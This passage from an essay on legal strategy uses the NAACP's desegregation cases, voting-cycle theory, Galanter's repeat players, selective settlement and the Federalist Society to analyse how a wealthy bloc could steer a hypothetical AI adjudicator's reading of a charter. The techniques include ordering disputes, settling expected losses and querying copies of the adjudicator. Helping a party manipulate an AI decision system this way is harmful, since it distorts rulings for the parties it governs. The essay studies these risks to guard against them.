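That case came from Oklahoma, where Ada Sipuel had applied to the state's only law school. The Oklahoma courts ruled against her for the same reason Bluford had lost: she had not asked the state for a separate school. In *Sipuel v. Board of Regents* (1948), the justices took four days to rule that Oklahoma must offer her a legal education as soon as it offered one to anyone else, so a black applicant no longer had to request a segregated school and wait for it.

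Oklahoma responded by opening a law school for her in the state capitol within weeks. She refused to attend, and her lawyers asked the Supreme Court to find that the state had violated the Court's order. In *Fisher v. Hurst* (1948), which bears her married name, the Court declined, noting that her original petition had not raised the question of whether a separate law school could ever satisfy the Constitution. The NAACP learned from this that its next case had to raise that question.

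Heman Sweatt's case against the University of Texas raised that question. Texas had also created a separate law school, with 5 professors to the university's 16 and about a quarter as many books. In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), the Court ordered the university to admit him. It gave most weight to qualities that nobody could count and no state could give a new school, however much it spent, such as the school's reputation, the influence of its graduates and its standing in the state. The justices had called much the same advantages beside the point when Gaines raised them.

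The Court decided *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents* on the same day. George McLaurin was already studying for a doctorate at the University of Oklahoma, with the same teachers and books as everybody else, but the university made him sit apart in class, in the library and in the cafeteria. The justices held that this harmed his education because it kept him from discussing his work with other students. Separation could now be unlawful even where the facilities were identical, although the Court still declined to reconsider *Plessy*.

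*Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) brought together cases about ordinary public schools in Kansas, South Carolina and elsewhere. In Kansas the buildings, courses and teachers' qualifications were roughly equal, so the justices could not rule for the children merely by finding that the state had underfunded their schools. They held unanimously that separate schools are inherently unequal, and argued that the intangible losses they had recognised in the two 1950 cases affected children even more.

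Each decision ruled out the states' latest way of keeping the races apart while complying with *Plessy*, and the states then found another. Their responses therefore determined the order of the legal questions at least as much as Houston's plan did.

### Planning and luck

Tushnet went through the NAACP's own files and found that the campaign was less planned than popular accounts suggest. One such account, the online history *The NAACP and School Inequality*, calls Margold's report the campaign's blueprint. Sims (1989), reviewing Tushnet's *The NAACP's Legal Strategy Against Segregated Education, 1925-1950*, summarises the evidence. The lawyers took up "targets of opportunity" within a broad aim. They litigated heavily in Maryland, Virginia and North Carolina because they could get there easily, and Maryland was the home of Thurgood Marshall, who succeeded Houston. They turned down a would-be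 medical student with poor test scores, but they represented Gaines even though they feared he was the wrong plaintiff. Alongside the university cases, they ran separate lawsuits over teachers' pay and school buildings.

In Tushnet's account, even the NAACP's decision in 1950 to attack segregation directly did not follow from the precedents. Marshall had wanted to do it since 1945 but waited because an earlier decision would have split the organization. Almost nothing happened in the law during those five years to make a direct attack more sensible.

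Carter, who had worked on the campaign, disagreed. He argued that the lawsuits over teachers' pay were a different programme, and that including them makes the campaign look more haphazard than it was. Margold, Houston and Marshall chose different targets but always meant to have segregation itself declared unconstitutional. The lawyers had already attacked segregation directly in a brief for a California case in 1947, and had decided to use social scientists as witnesses before Sweatt's trial gave them the chance. Carter also pointed out that Tushnet worked from letters and memoranda, while the staff settled much of their strategy in unrecorded conversations.

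The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, as Sims also thought. The lawyers had a fixed goal and a rough plan for reaching it, but they did not control which plaintiffs came forward, how the states would respond or who sat on the Supreme Court. A bloc of communities could control more, because its members could set exit charges to provoke particular disputes and pay people to remain available as claimants.

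Sims also warns that all such histories may give strategy too much credit. He sometimes inherited constitutional cases in state courts when he would have preferred federal ones, and he won them anyway. If he had been able to choose the federal courts and had won there, he would have credited his own shrewdness, and a historian who interviewed him would probably have agreed. He wanted studies of failed campaigns because scholars prefer to write about victories. The NAACP's success shows that a sequence of cases can end in a reversal of doctrine, but it is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

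### What Brown changed in practice

After Murray's victory, Houston warned his supporters that they knew better than anyone "the difference between the law in books and the law in action". In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that courts can bring about little social change without the help of the other branches of government. In the southern states, barely 1 in 100 black children went to school with white children in 1963–64, almost ten years after *Brown*. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then allowed the federal government to withhold money from segregated schools, and in 1965 Congress greatly increased the money at stake. The share rose to about a third by 1968–69 and about nine in ten by 1972–73.

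One reply is that *Brown* helped to produce the laws that Rosenberg credits. *The Decline of the Idea of Caste* (2004), an article from the American Federation of Teachers, says that the decision gave the civil rights movement a "tremendous boost". Rosenberg had found little sign of that influence in press coverage, opinion polls or the words of activists. The historian David Garrow answered that the ruling had encouraged the black activists of Montgomery, Alabama, who began their bus boycott in 1955. Michael Klarman, a legal historian, proposed a less direct route, in which *Brown* provoked a violent backlash in the South that turned northern voters in favour of civil rights laws. The timing also suggests that the courts deserve some credit, since the steepest rise in the figures came after 1968, when the Supreme Court began to demand that school districts integrate at once.

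The figures do show that the ruling achieved very little on its own for a decade. The Legal Defense Fund, which began as the NAACP's legal arm, makes a similar distinction in *Renewing the Promise of Brown* (2024). It counts the legal end of state-imposed segregation as achieved in 1954 and equal education as unfinished.

Rosenberg's argument would do little to reassure communities that feared slow capture, because it concerns how far people obey a ruling and doesn't address how a series of cases changes the way judges interpret the law. Southern officials could ignore *Brown* because the Supreme Court could not enforce it itself. An AI adjudicator would enforce its own decisions, so a change in its reading of the charter would take effect immediately, even if no one else agreed.

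### When majorities run in a circle

The NAACP's cases came before a court whose membership kept changing. Of the eight justices who decided Gaines's case, only Hugo Black and Stanley Reed were still there for Sweatt's. We therefore cannot separate the effect of the cases' order from the effect of the new justices. The law professor Maxwell Stearns has argued that the order of cases can determine the law even if the judges and their views stay the same.

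In *Grains of Sand or Butterfly Effect*, Stearns (2013) takes his example from a later stage of the same struggle. On one day in 1982, the Supreme Court ruled on two state measures against busing, the practice of transporting children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to integrate the schools racially. One majority struck down Washington State's measure, and another upheld California's. But a third majority thought the two measures were legally the same. If the Washington case had come a year earlier and the justices had followed precedent, those who saw no difference would have had to strike down California's measure too. If the California case had come first, both measures would have survived.

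The example assumes that judges defer strongly to precedent. Four of the five who saw no difference between the measures wanted to uphold both, so in the first sequence they would have had to apply a ruling from which they had just dissented. Stearns acknowledges that real justices might instead find a distinction between the measures. In that case the order would still affect the court's reasoning, which the justices would have to stretch to fit the result.

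His general theory comes from social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Suppose three judges must settle what "unreasonably hinder" allows a community to demand of people who leave, and they rank three possible readings differently. Under a cap, the community may take up to 30% of the leaver's wealth. Under a cost rule, it may recover whatever it spent on the leaver. Under a notice rule, it may charge nothing but can insist on a year's notice.

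| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Cap | Cost | Notice |
| Judge 2 | Cost | Notice | Cap |
| Judge 3 | Notice | Cap | Cost |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer the cap to the cost rule. Judges 1 and 2 prefer the cost rule to the notice rule. Judges 2 and 3 prefer the notice rule to the cap. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each judge's own preferences are consistent. Whichever reading the court adopts, two of the three judges would prefer a different one.

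Stare decisis stops the circling, because the court does not reconsider a reading it has already rejected. It also lets whoever arranges the disputes choose which reading survives. A bloc that spends heavily on its members' education would want the cost rule, and only the cap can beat that rule. So the bloc first arranges a dispute between the cap and notice. Notice wins by two votes to one, which eliminates the cap. In the next dispute the bloc defends the cost rule against notice and wins, again by two to one. If the first dispute had been between the cost rule and notice, the cost rule would have won and then lost to the cap.

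Judge 3 could defeat the bloc's plan by looking ahead. Judge 3 prefers notice to the cap but ranks the cost rule last. If Judge 3 voted for the cap in the first dispute, the cap would remain available and defeat the cost rule later. The plan therefore works best against judges who vote sincerely on each dispute as it arrives, which is how most people would want a judge to vote.

Many disagreements don't produce a circle. If the three judges differed only over how high a cap should be, and each preferred figures closer to their own, the middle judge's figure would beat every other in a direct vote. The order of the votes would then matter much less. The danger arises when the judges disagree about both what kind of limit the charter sets and how strict it should be.

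A legislature can escape a circle by trading votes or doing nothing, as Stearns argues in *From Lujan to Laidlaw*, an earlier article on environmental cases. A court generally has to decide the disputes that reach it. The US Supreme Court can decline most appeals, but this is hard when lower courts have given conflicting answers, which litigants can bring about. An adjudicator that had to answer every dispute between communities would be even less able to wait.

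### Standing and the "grains of sand"

Stearns believes that the rules of standing, which determine who may sue, already give American courts a partial defence. In federal court, claimants must show that they have suffered an actual injury, that the defendant caused it and that the court can remedy it. Courts are also reluctant to hear people who assert somebody else's rights or complain of a harm that everyone shares. A campaigning organisation therefore cannot take up a stranger's grievance whenever it would fit the planned sequence, and has to wait until a suitable claimant suffers a suitable injury. The order of cases still shapes the law, but litigants have less control over that order, which depends more on chance.

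The end of the Gaines case shows how a requirement of this kind can stop even a well-prepared litigant. Houston had lawyers, a favourable Supreme Court ruling and a new law school that he was ready to challenge, but he had no case without a particular young man who wanted to attend the University of Missouri.

Jonathan Siegel, another law professor, thinks that Stearns greatly exaggerates the obstacle. Interest groups look for ideal plaintiffs, and people may deliberately put themselves in harm's way in order to sue, as Plessy did. Siegel lists cases in which the Court avoided a question on such grounds and then faced it again within two to four years. In 1961, for instance, the justices dismissed a challenge to Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, and in 1965 they struck down the ban in a case that the same activists had brought. He argues that if standing only delays such people, it is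 a minor obstacle.

Stearns replies that a delay of two to four years can change the outcome. Since 1790, a new justice has joined the Supreme Court about every 1.9 years on average. If the justices would have split five to four, a random departure has a 5 in 9 chance of removing a member of the majority. Two justices left between the Connecticut cases, and both replacements voted to strike down the ban. Stearns thinks it plausible that the Court of 1961 would have upheld it. Delays also send cases to different trial judges and different panels on appeal. He compares the result to the butterfly effect, because a tiny change can have large consequences that nobody can trace.

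Stearns admits that he cannot test any of this. George and Pushaw (2002), in *How is Constitutional Law Made?*, admire the theory but think it often gives a good reason to keep a rule without showing why the rule arose. They also think Stearns tends to read the historical evidence to fit his thesis. Stearns does not claim that the justices had voting cycles in mind. His argument that standing serves as a defence is therefore plausible, but supported only by some suggestive examples.

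Much of his reply depends on turnover among human judges. An AI adjudicator might decide disputes for decades without a change in membership, so a bloc that waited three years for a suitable claimant would still face the same judge. The wait would hurt the bloc only if another community's dispute arrived first or if engineers replaced the model in the meantime. Siegel's objection is therefore stronger against an AI adjudicator than against the court he was writing about.

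Standing rules also favor some parties over others. Heather Elliott notes that courts readily hear businesses that object to a regulation, because it affects them directly, but often turn away the people it protects. Under the charter, a community whose exit charge was challenged would always have a right to be heard, but members who had never tried to leave because they could not afford to might find it much harder to show an injury.

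### Circles inside an AI

A single AI adjudicator that ranked the possible readings consistently would not produce a circle. But its designers might well prefer a panel of three models, perhaps each trained by a different group of communities, so that no group had to trust another group's model. If the panel decided by majority vote, the models could be in the same position as the three judges. This could happen however intelligent the models were, because it follows from the arithmetic of voting.

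A single model could also make circular choices if it weighed several values in the wrong way. Suppose it compares two readings of the charter by their effects on the leaver's freedom, the community's finances and peace between communities, and chooses the reading that does better on at least two of the three. Each value then counts like one judge's vote. With the same rankings as in the table, the model would choose the cap over the cost rule, the cost rule over the notice rule, and the notice rule over the cap.

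Designers could avoid this by having the model give each reading a single overall score. A ranking by score cannot be circular, so the highest-scoring reading would win in any order, as long as the scores stayed the same from one dispute to the next. But somebody would have to decide how much weight to give a leaver's freedom relative to a community's finances, and communities with different values may have wanted a panel precisely because they could not agree on that.

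### The same technique against an injustice

The NAACP's campaign fits the definition of slow capture well, to the extent that its lawyers' choice and timing of cases produced the new reading of the Fourteenth Amendment. Yet *Brown* corrected a grave injustice. An adjudicator that rejected every planned sequence of disputes would have rejected this one and left in force *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which also came from a planned case.

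How the rulings worked distinguishes the NAACP from the imagined bloc better than their resources do. The NAACP was poor and the bloc is rich, but being poor does not make a party right about the charter. The NAACP's finance director once warned that Gaines's case would have to be abandoned for lack of money, while the states had public funds and whole legislatures behind them. Two carefully chosen disputes about exit charges can mislead readers who never learn how the adjudicator would decide the cases in between. Houston's cases, by contrast, made judges look at facts that "separate but equal" had allowed them to ignore, such as that no law school in Missouri would admit Gaines. If the question is heard again with all the facts in view, a reading that depends on gaps in the record should fail, and one based on facts the record used to omit should survive.

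The campaign also had a justification that a bloc of powerful communities would lack. Southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting, so the NAACP had no realistic chance of winning the same change from their legislatures. If the charter gave every community a fair chance to propose amendments, a party would have less excuse for obtaining a new rule through a series of disputes. But if amendment were practically impossible, litigation might be the only way to correct a serious mistake.

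Any rule that makes it harder to arrange disputes will also most hinder those with the least money. Missouri only had to wait while Houston looked for another student. A rich bloc could keep a dozen claimants ready and replace any who disappeared.

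## Settling the disputes that would be lost

A party with money can end a dispute by paying its opponent to drop it before the judge rules. The opponent gets most of what it asked for, and no ruling enters the record. If one party does this whenever it expects to lose, the remaining rulings will favour it, even if the judge treats everybody alike.

### Galanter's repeat players

The best-known account of this tactic is the legal scholar Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which offers a set of conjectures about American courts. Galanter contrasts repeat players, who go to court often, with one-shotters, who go rarely. An insurance company is a repeat player, and an injured driver who claims against it is a one-shotter. The claim may be worth more than everything the driver owns, while the company handles thousands like it. The two labels are ends of a scale. Galanter's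 ideal repeat player also has the resources to pursue its long-run interests, which excludes a destitute alcoholic who is constantly in court.

He lists nine advantages of repeat players. They know from experience what will decide a later dispute, so they write the contract and keep records accordingly. They have specialists and spread the cost over many cases. They get to know court officials. Their reputation as fighters makes their threats believable, and they can risk a total loss in one case for a better average over many. The other four advantages concern the rules. Repeat players can lobby for favourable rules or litigate for them. They are better at telling which rules will matter in practice, and they can pay to have those rules enforced.

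Galanter uses the phrase "playing for rules" for litigation that aims at later cases. He divides the outcome of a case into a tangible part, such as money, and a rule part. A one-shotter wants the money, because she expects no later case in which the rule would help her. A repeat player may give up money for a better rule. It will therefore tend to settle cases where it expects an unfavourable rule, and to fight or appeal those most likely to produce a good one. Galanter infers that precedents will tend to favour repeat players. His argument requires only that one result influence the next in a way the repeat player can predict, so it would also apply to an adjudicator that treated its past rulings as persuasive rather than binding.

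His most detailed example comes from Stewart Macaulay's research on car manufacturers and their dealers. The federal Good Faith Act allowed dealers to sue when manufacturers cancelled their franchises. The manufacturers wanted rulings that would guide their staff, so they could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000. They settled the cases where the facts favoured the dealer and fought the rest. The dealers mostly wanted money and accepted the settlements, so the courts heard a run of cases that suited the manufacturers.

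Another of Galanter's examples supports him less well. The US government's lawyers appealed only a tenth of the defeats they could have taken to the Supreme Court, while their opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. Yet the government won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought, barely more than the two-thirds that all appellants won. Its advantage was larger in the appeals its opponents brought. It won 56 percent of those in 1964–66, while parties defending an appeal usually won about a third. Careful selection of appeals therefore explains little of the government's success.

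Galanter says that litigants, legal tradition and judges' own preferences all shape the law, and that few lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the rule is. Organisations also fail to follow their own best strategy. For example, an insurance company may fight a large claim that it ought to settle, because no employee wants to answer for the payment.

### What studies of winners can show

Most later research has tested a simpler claim, that repeat players win more often. Songer, Sheehan and Haire's *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999) found that repeat players with strong organisations were much more likely to win than one-shotters in the US federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues' *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (1987) found a smaller advantage in a sample of 5,904 cases from 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Stronger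 parties did better across periods and types of case, but generally not by much.

The pattern does not hold at the US Supreme Court. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* compared ten categories of litigants there over 36 years. Their success rates differed widely, but those with more resources did not consistently do better, and the changing ideology of the justices seemed to matter more. *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* (Epp 1999), a review of the research that followed Galanter's essay, attributes such findings to the greater freedom of judges on national high courts to make policy. An AI adjudicator with no court above it would have similar freedom, so its reading of the charter might matter more than the parties' wealth.

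These studies are weak evidence about settlement in either direction, because a count of wins doesn't show why a party won. A company that wins 80 percent of its decided cases might have better lawyers, or it might have settled the cases it would have lost. It may also be unclear who came out ahead. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, point out that some winners could have got the same result without going to court, while some losers gain something from the attempt.

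*Why the "Haves" do not necessarily come out ahead* (2010) examined a private British ombudsman scheme that handled complaints against firms. It tentatively proposes that the informality of such schemes makes it harder for repeat players to play for rules, but makes decision makers more likely to rely on mental shortcuts. An adjudicator that ignored its past rulings might likewise replace one source of bias with another.

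### How winners vanish from the record

Catherine Albiston studied how courts interpreted the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, as well as who won the cases. The Act entitles many American workers to time off for their own illness, for a new child or to care for a sick relative. Because it was new, courts had no earlier opinions on it to follow, and their first opinions could influence later ones.

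Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, analysed the judicial opinions interpreting the Family and Medical Leave Act and traced them to the points in a lawsuit where judges can make law. She describes a paradox of "losing by winning". A worker who uses the Act to get a good settlement wins her dispute, but the settlement often keeps her experience out of the cases in which judges decide what the Act means. In *Institutional Inequality and the Mobilization of the Family and Medical Leave Act* (2010), Albiston concludes that procedural rules screen out the cases most likely to lead to broad readings of workers' rights.

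American procedure can produce this effect even if no employer plans it. An employer can ask for summary judgment, which ends a case before trial if the worker has too little evidence for a reasonable jury to find in her favour. A judge who grants the request usually writes an opinion against the worker, but if the judge refuses, the employer faces a trial and has a strong reason to settle.

Workers may also lose at this stage because they are poor. Grossman and colleagues quote a 1995 opinion in a race discrimination case, in which Judge Richard Posner observed that an hourly worker can seldom expect enough compensation to justify spending heavily on evidence, while employers spend heavily to deter other claims. He ruled for the employer but wrote that there was no basis for confidence that it had not discriminated. A later reader who looked only at the result could easily conclude that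 the claim was weak, when the worker may only have lacked the money to prove it.

Albiston's research is closer to direct evidence of slow capture than win-rate studies are, because it connects the course of litigation to the content of the law. But nobody can observe how judges would have ruled in the cases that settled, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

### The settlement calculation

A calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose an even-handed adjudicator would rule for the bloc in 50 of its 100 disputes with other communities. The bloc predicts each result with 80 percent accuracy and settles every dispute it expects to lose.

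The bloc recognises 40 of the 50 disputes it would win and lets them proceed, but it needlessly settles the other 10. It settles 40 of the 50 it would lose and fights the other 10 by mistake. The adjudicator therefore decides 50 disputes, and the bloc wins 40 of them. The record shows the bloc winning 80 percent of the time, although it deserved to win only half of the 100 disputes.

If each side would win half the disputes, the favourable share of the record always equals the accuracy of the forecasts. The last two columns of the table show that the same method also makes a party with a weaker position look stronger than it is.

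| Accuracy of forecasts | Won and lost, if the bloc would win 50 of 100 | Favourable share | Won and lost, if the bloc would win 20 of 100 | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 and 25 | 50% | 10 and 40 | 20% |
| 60% | 30 and 20 | 60% | 12 and 32 | 27% |
| 70% | 35 and 15 | 70% | 14 and 24 | 37% |
| 80% | 40 and 10 | 80% | 16 and 16 | 50% |
| 90% | 45 and 5 | 90% | 18 and 8 | 69% |
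| 100% | 50 and 0 | 100% | 20 and 0 | 100% |

If the bloc would win a share *p* of all disputes and forecasts their outcomes with accuracy *a*, the favourable share of the record is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). Selective settlement multiplies the ratio of wins to losses by four at 80 percent accuracy and by nine at 90 percent. A bloc that could question copies of the adjudicator might approach the bottom row.

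The calculation assumes that opponents accept every offer. If they accepted only half, chosen at random, the adjudicator would also decide 25 of the disputes that the bloc had hoped to settle. The bloc would win 5 of those and lose 20. Its total would be 45 wins and 30 losses, a win rate of 60 percent instead of 80.

A high win rate does not by itself change what the charter permits, but it would mislead an adjudicator that treated the rate as evidence, for instance by reasoning that communities usually win disputes over exit charges. An adjudicator that compared the facts of disputes would be affected more by which rulings were missing. If it would permit charges up to 0.30 and the bloc mistakenly fought over a charge of 0.32, that single defeat would show readers almost exactly where the limit lay, no matter how many disputes the bloc had won. Forecasting errors are most likely near the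 limit, where rulings are also most informative.

A cautious bloc would therefore settle close disputes as well as hopeless ones. Earlier, a single ruling against a charge of 0.40 defeated the bloc's plan to move the apparent limit to 0.60. The bloc could keep that ruling out of the record by settling with whoever challenged the charge. If it won at 0.25, lost at 0.90 and settled every dispute in between, a reader who relied on the nearest precedent would put the limit at 0.575, midway between the two. The bloc would give up a few disputes it could have won.

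### When the opponent is a one-shotter

Suppose ten people, each owning 200,000, leave the bloc in a year, and the bloc charges each of them 0.40 of what they own. Each pays 80,000, which is 20,000 more than the adjudicator would allow. One of them joins a small community that rarely receives newcomers, and that community challenges the charge. It cares about its new member and doesn't expect another such dispute for decades.

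A ruling would save this leaver 20,000. If the bloc then had to reduce the charge for all ten, it would lose 200,000. Any settlement between those two figures leaves both parties better off than a ruling would, while the other nine leavers keep overpaying. The small community does nothing wrong by accepting, and its adviser would probably recommend it.

The bargain works only if the other nine don't hear about it. If they all demanded a refund of 20,000, the bloc would save nothing by avoiding the ruling. Galanter mentions that settlements in car accident claims had "a kind of precedent value" because lawyers shared information about them. Publishing settled disputes could have a similar effect.

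One-shotters might also refuse to settle because they want a public ruling in their favour. Galanter thinks repeat players gain less from managing settlements where people care about the rule itself. He cites a survey that asked Detroit residents how they had wanted their most serious problem resolved. None of those with a landlord-tenant problem said they wanted justice or vindication of their rights, compared with 4 percent of those with a problem over an expensive purchase and 31 percent of those with a discrimination problem. A community that regarded exit charges as a form of captivity might behave more like the people who had suffered discrimination, though most of that group still wanted something other than justice or vindication.

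### When two repeat players meet

A large community that often takes in people leaving other communities can settle strategically too. Suppose either side can end a dispute by giving the other what it asks for, and does so whenever it expects to lose. Each side predicts the outcome correctly 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The adjudicator then decides only the disputes that both sides expect to win.

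The bloc would win 50 of the disputes and wants to proceed with 40 of them, but its opponent foresees defeat in 32 of those 40 and concedes. That leaves 8 wins for the bloc and, by the same reasoning, 8 for its opponent, so the record is balanced again.

If the opponent forecasts with 60 percent accuracy, the bloc wins 16 disputes and loses 6, so 73 percent of the record favours it. If the opponent's forecasts are no better than chance, the bloc wins 20 and loses 5, or 80 percent, the same share as if only the bloc settled strategically. Strategic settlement by both sides therefore removes the bias only when they forecast equally well.

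Even then, 84 of the 100 disputes produce no ruling, which leaves a bloc wide gaps between precedents to exploit. The two sides would probably also misjudge many of the same disputes. If their forecasts always agreed, one side would concede every time and there would be no rulings.

Conceding isn't always possible, since an opponent that wants a ruling may refuse the money. The result then depends on how much each side values the rule. If one large community expected to receive all ten leavers, a ruling would be worth 200,000 to its new members, and the bloc could not profitably offer enough to prevent it. If ten communities expected one leaver each, the bloc could buy off whichever one complained. The ten could protect themselves by agreeing in advance that none would settle alone. Galanter recommended this kind of organisation for one-shotters, and Epp reports evidence that it works, including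 research on campaigns for equal pay and on lawyers who won housing rights for homeless families.

Galanter expected repeat players to rarely sue each other, because they value their relationship and can threaten to end it. He made exceptions for parties who disagree about values and for those who cannot end the relationship. Communities that hold different values and live under one charter fit both exceptions. He also expected repeat players who do go to court to spend heavily on developing the rules and to appeal often. That would fill the record with disputes that both sides had argued well.

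### Piscataway and the power to erase a ruling

A dispute about values can still end in a payment. In 1989 the school board of Piscataway, New Jersey, had to dismiss one of two teachers who had started on the same day and whom it considered equally qualified. It kept Debra Williams, the only black teacher in her department, for the sake of diversity, and dismissed Sharon Taxman, who was white. Taxman sued. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled that the board had broken employment discrimination law, and the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the board's appeal.

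Civil rights groups feared that the justices would use the case to restrict affirmative action nationwide. It was a poor case for them, because the board had no past discrimination to remedy and Taxman had lost her job rather than missed a promotion. In November 1997, about two months before the hearing, the board settled with her for $433,500. A coalition called the Black Leadership Forum raised about 70 percent of the money, although none of its member groups was a party to the case.

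Taxman received compensation, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the question her case had raised. In 2003 the justices accepted diversity as a reason for considering race in university admissions. Nobody can know whether a ruling in Taxman's case would have changed that decision. The settlement shows that people with a long-term interest in a rule, not only corporations, will pay large sums to prevent a ruling, even in someone else's dispute.

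The settlement left the appeals court's decision in force as a precedent in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. To remove it, the parties would have needed vacatur, an order that erases a judgment. A losing party may offer its opponent extra money to join the request. The winner keeps the benefit of its victory, and the loser is free of the precedent.

If parties could have decisions vacated on request, the bloc would not need to forecast which disputes it would win. It could let the adjudicator decide all 100, keep its 50 wins and pay its opponents to help erase the 50 defeats, leaving an entirely favourable record.

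The Supreme Court limited this practice in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994). A federal appeals court had ruled against a bank in a bankruptcy dispute with the owner of an Idaho shopping centre. The two sides settled after the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case, and the bank asked the justices to vacate the ruling. They unanimously refused because the bank, by settling, had voluntarily given up its chance to have the ruling reversed. The Court added that precedents are "not merely the property of private litigants" and benefit the legal community as a whole. It held that exceptional circumstances might justify vacatur, but that an agreement between the parties to seek it is not enough.

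An adjudicator could adopt a stricter version of this rule, under which a settlement would never be grounds for erasing a ruling. But the rule would protect only rulings that already exist. A bloc that could no longer erase its defeats by settling afterward would have more reason to settle before a ruling, and it would depend more on accurately predicting which disputes it would lose.

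## Changing how the adjudicator reads its rules: the Federalist Society

A party might be able to change how the adjudicator reads the charter even if it cannot control which disputes the adjudicator decides. If most lawyers and scholars who wrote about the charter came to believe that "unreasonably hinder" meant something milder, the adjudicator might adopt their reading in the next dispute over exit charges, whoever brought it. The closest human example is the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers that a few law students founded in 1982.

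The Federalist Society holds debates and conferences, teaches its members a way of thinking about law, and introduces them to one another. By the mid-2010s it had more than 40,000 members, about a quarter of them students, and its 200 student chapters held around 1,000 events a year. It doesn't choose plaintiffs, supply lawyers or plan appeals, as the NAACP did. Hollis-Brusky (2015), in *Understanding Federalist Society Network Influence*, the opening chapter of a book on the Society, adds that it doesn't lobby Congress, endorse candidates for judgeships or file briefs in other people's cases, although its members do all of these things.

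### Why judges need outside ideas

The political scientist Steven Teles described how conservatives arrived at this approach in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). In the 1970s they copied the liberal law firms that brought test cases, with little success. They did better once they invested in law schools, scholarship and professional networks. Teles thought these investments worked because American law is so technical and professionalised that ideas, contacts and the framing of an issue have unusual influence.

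Judges, unlike legislators, also have to justify their decisions in written opinions that other lawyers will accept as law, so a judge who wants to depart from precedent needs an argument that the profession takes seriously. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Hollis-Brusky quotes, observed that an argument moves from "positively loony" to "positively thinkable" faster when powerful people are willing to make it. The Society gave conservatives a place to develop their legal arguments and gave the people who made them professional standing. The main theory it developed was originalism, which holds that judges should follow the meaning the Constitution had when it was adopted.

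The Society also watches the judges it helped shape. Conservatives had long complained that Republican appointees to the Supreme Court, such as Harry Blackmun and David Souter, moved left because they wanted the approval of liberal Washington. Steven Calabresi, one of the Society's founders, told Hollis-Brusky that criticism from law schools, journalists and groups like the Society "absolutely" helps keep conservative justices in check. A justice who cares what fellow originalists think has a reason to stay consistent long after appointment.

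To find out whether the Society's ideas reached the Supreme Court, Hollis-Brusky listed 1,190 people who had spoken at its national conferences between 1982 and 2012. She left out the liberals who came to argue the other side. She used speeches, articles and interviews to establish what the leading members believed about each area of law. For each case, she recorded which of them took part as justices, clerks, lower-court judges or lawyers, or by writing outside briefs. She then coded the opinions and briefs for references to members' scholarship and to the historical sources that originalists favour.

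This method can show where an opinion's reasoning came from, but not whether the reasoning changed anyone's vote, and Hollis-Brusky doesn't claim that it did. She also chose areas of law that had already turned conservative, so her book cannot show how often the Society's ideas failed. *It's the Network* (Hollis-Brusky 2013), an earlier study, covered 12 cases from 1983 to 2001 and found that members' ideas reached the Court's opinions most successfully where the Court moved furthest from its established doctrine. This may be because judges most need outside ideas when precedent gives them the least support. But the same pattern would appear if the Court had already decided to change its doctrine and then looked for something to cite.

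### A theory that lost in 1988

The President's power to dismiss officials shows how long an idea can take to become law. The US Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a President, but the only way of removing officials it mentions is impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and described the power to remove executive officers broadly. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it held that *Myers* didn't apply to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whom Congress had allowed the President to dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court upheld that restriction because it regarded the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial rather than executive. Dozens of agencies later gained similar protection.

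According to the unitary executive theory, all executive power belongs to the President, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. *Helping Ideas Have Consequences* (Hollis-Brusky, 2011) traces the theory from scattered law review articles in the 1970s to the Justice Department under Ronald Reagan. In 1981 the department's lawyers used a rough version of it to defend White House supervision of new regulations. In 1983 they used it to argue that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, could not contradict the government's position in court. By 1988 they were supporting it with long passages of evidence about the founders' intentions.

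Some of the lawyers had to be persuaded first. Michael Rappaport, who joined the department in 1986, recalled that his administrative law course at Yale had barely mentioned the President. Reagan's attorney general, Edwin Meese, arranged seminars on the subject, which helped win over Charles Fried, who argued the government's cases before the Supreme Court.

The Court was harder to convince. When Fried relied on the theory in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), one justice called it a "novel doctrine". Fried won, but on more general grounds. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court upheld a law that protected independent prosecutors from dismissal, and only Antonin Scalia accepted the theory. Laurence Silberman, the appeals judge whose ruling the Court reversed, later compared himself to a Confederate general after Gettysburg.

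Yet the defeat drew attention to the theory. Between 1973 and 1988, 38 American law review articles mentioned a "unitary executive", and 76 did in the next four years. While Democrats held the White House in the 1990s, the Society and its members in universities continued to develop the idea. The phrase appeared in 27 executive-branch documents between 1981 and 2000, and in 90 during George W. Bush's eight years as president. A litigant who loses a test case usually has to find another, but the Society's scholars could keep developing the theory without one.

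### From Free Enterprise Fund to Slaughter

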